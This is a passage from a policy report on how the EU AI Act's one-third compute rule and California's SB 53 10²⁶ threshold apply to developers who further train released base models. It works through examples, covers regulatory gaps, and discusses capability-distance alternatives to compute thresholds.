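A second developer that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. Its duties are much heavier if the base model poses systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the new model does too. In that case, the developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

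The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a September review, still lists the 10²⁵ threshold for general-purpose models as in force.

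If a developer takes an 8-billion-parameter base model trained on 15 trillion tokens and trains it on another trillion, the added compute is 6.7 per cent of the original, far below the one-third threshold. Exceeding the threshold would take more than 5 trillion tokens. Alibaba's further training of Qwen2.5-Coder, at 31 per cent, would have fallen just short even if another developer had done it. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present.

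If the second developer cannot estimate the compute used to train the base model, a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP applies. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion more tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is above that threshold. A first developer that keeps its token count secret can therefore make the second developer a provider when it otherwise would not be. The threshold would also apply to Poland's Bielik 11B v3 if its developers could not estimate the compute behind Mistral 7B, and the model's 7.4 × 10²² FLOP of further training would exceed it.

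Cursor says it added three times the base's compute, which is nine times the one-third threshold. The Commission counts the compute used to train the inherited weights towards the new model's total. Kimi K2.5's pretraining took 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the total would be about 2.4 × 10²⁵. The Commission would therefore presume systemic risk, even though the base's pretraining was below the 10²⁵ threshold. These duties would also apply to an American company if it offered the model in the EU.

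A relative threshold also lets several smaller changes add up. If three developers in turn each add 30 per cent to the training compute, and each treats the model it downloaded as the original, none of them crosses the threshold, but the last model has received 1.3³, or about 2.2, times the compute of the first.

### California's 10²⁶ threshold

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), became law in September 2025 and covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model.

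Most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Such a company must publish its methods for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information and report serious incidents. Legislators dropped a plan to require independent audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, so the law leaves most of the assessment to the developers themselves.

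The law is less clear about compute that someone else used. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another trains it further with 3 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but neither company has used 10²⁶ itself. On the most natural reading, neither is a frontier developer, so nobody has to assess the model.

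The threshold is so high that this question rarely arises for models built on released weights. The table shows how both laws apply to the two examples above.

| Further training | Share of base's compute | Above the EU's one-third threshold? | Combined compute (FLOP) | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens on an 8B base | 6.7% | No | 7.7 × 10²³ | No |
| Three times Kimi K2.5's pretraining compute | 300% | Yes | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | No |

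California's threshold could change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, divided responsibility more clearly before the governor vetoed it in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that anyone who fine-tuned one with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have had their own duties. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that cheaper fine-tuning would have remained the original developer's responsibility. The original developer would then have known to simulate attacks costing up to $10 million, which is almost exactly the range that OpenAI's assumed seven-figure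 budget covers.

### Compute as a measure of new risk

The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) warns that training compute may soon stop reflecting risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. The Commission's guidelines, for example, do not count the compute used to train a teacher model, so a developer can copy a large model's abilities into a student model and report only the student's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to tenfold when developers reuse models in such ways. They also proposed that fine-tuning should count under a US executive order, since revoked, once it used 15 per cent of the original training compute. The trillion-token run would still fall below that threshold.

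The experiments on filtered training data support the critics. O'Brien and colleagues restored much of a model's missing knowledge with 305 million tokens, less than 0.1% of its original training. The EU's threshold is about 600 times higher. A developer could also exceed it by training on trillions of tokens of harmless news, because the threshold depends on the amount of compute and doesn't account for what the new text teaches.

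One alternative is to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose testing a model's level in several broad abilities before and after the modification, then adding up the differences:

d = Σ |level after − level before|.

If a model's levels in four abilities go from 3, 4, 2 and 3 to 3, 4, 4 and 2, the distance is 0 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. The regulator would treat the model as new if the distance exceeded a chosen threshold. This measure captures broad changes well, but the distance might be small for a model that had learned a single dangerous subject. Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe a method that compares answers to individual questions, which can detect narrow changes if the test covers the right subject. They add that researchers still need to find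 out how well compute predicts either kind of change.

Defenders of compute thresholds answer that a developer can calculate compute before training begins, using only the model's size and the planned number of tokens, but can test abilities only once there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also argue that compute correlates with capability and that outsiders can verify the amount used. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pretraining.

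A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide early who must run tests, but outside verification is so far mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report. Falling below the threshold is also a poor reason to assume that a modification is safe, and the Commission leaves itself some room by calling its one-third test indicative.

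### Developers beyond the reach of both laws

Neither law would make a foreign military assess its model. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to those who place them on the EU market, which an army training a model for its own closed network does not do. California has no practical way to collect a civil penalty from a foreign army, and regulators in either jurisdiction might not know that the model exists.

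For such users, the only safety assessment may be the one the first developer ran before release. OpenAI designed its test around an attacker who could not have trained gpt-oss from scratch. A state that can train such a model gains less from the release. The harder case is a state with far more than a seven-figure budget and its own specialist data, but too few chips to pretrain a comparable model. Such a state would benefit greatly from the download and could train the model for much longer than OpenAI's test assumed.
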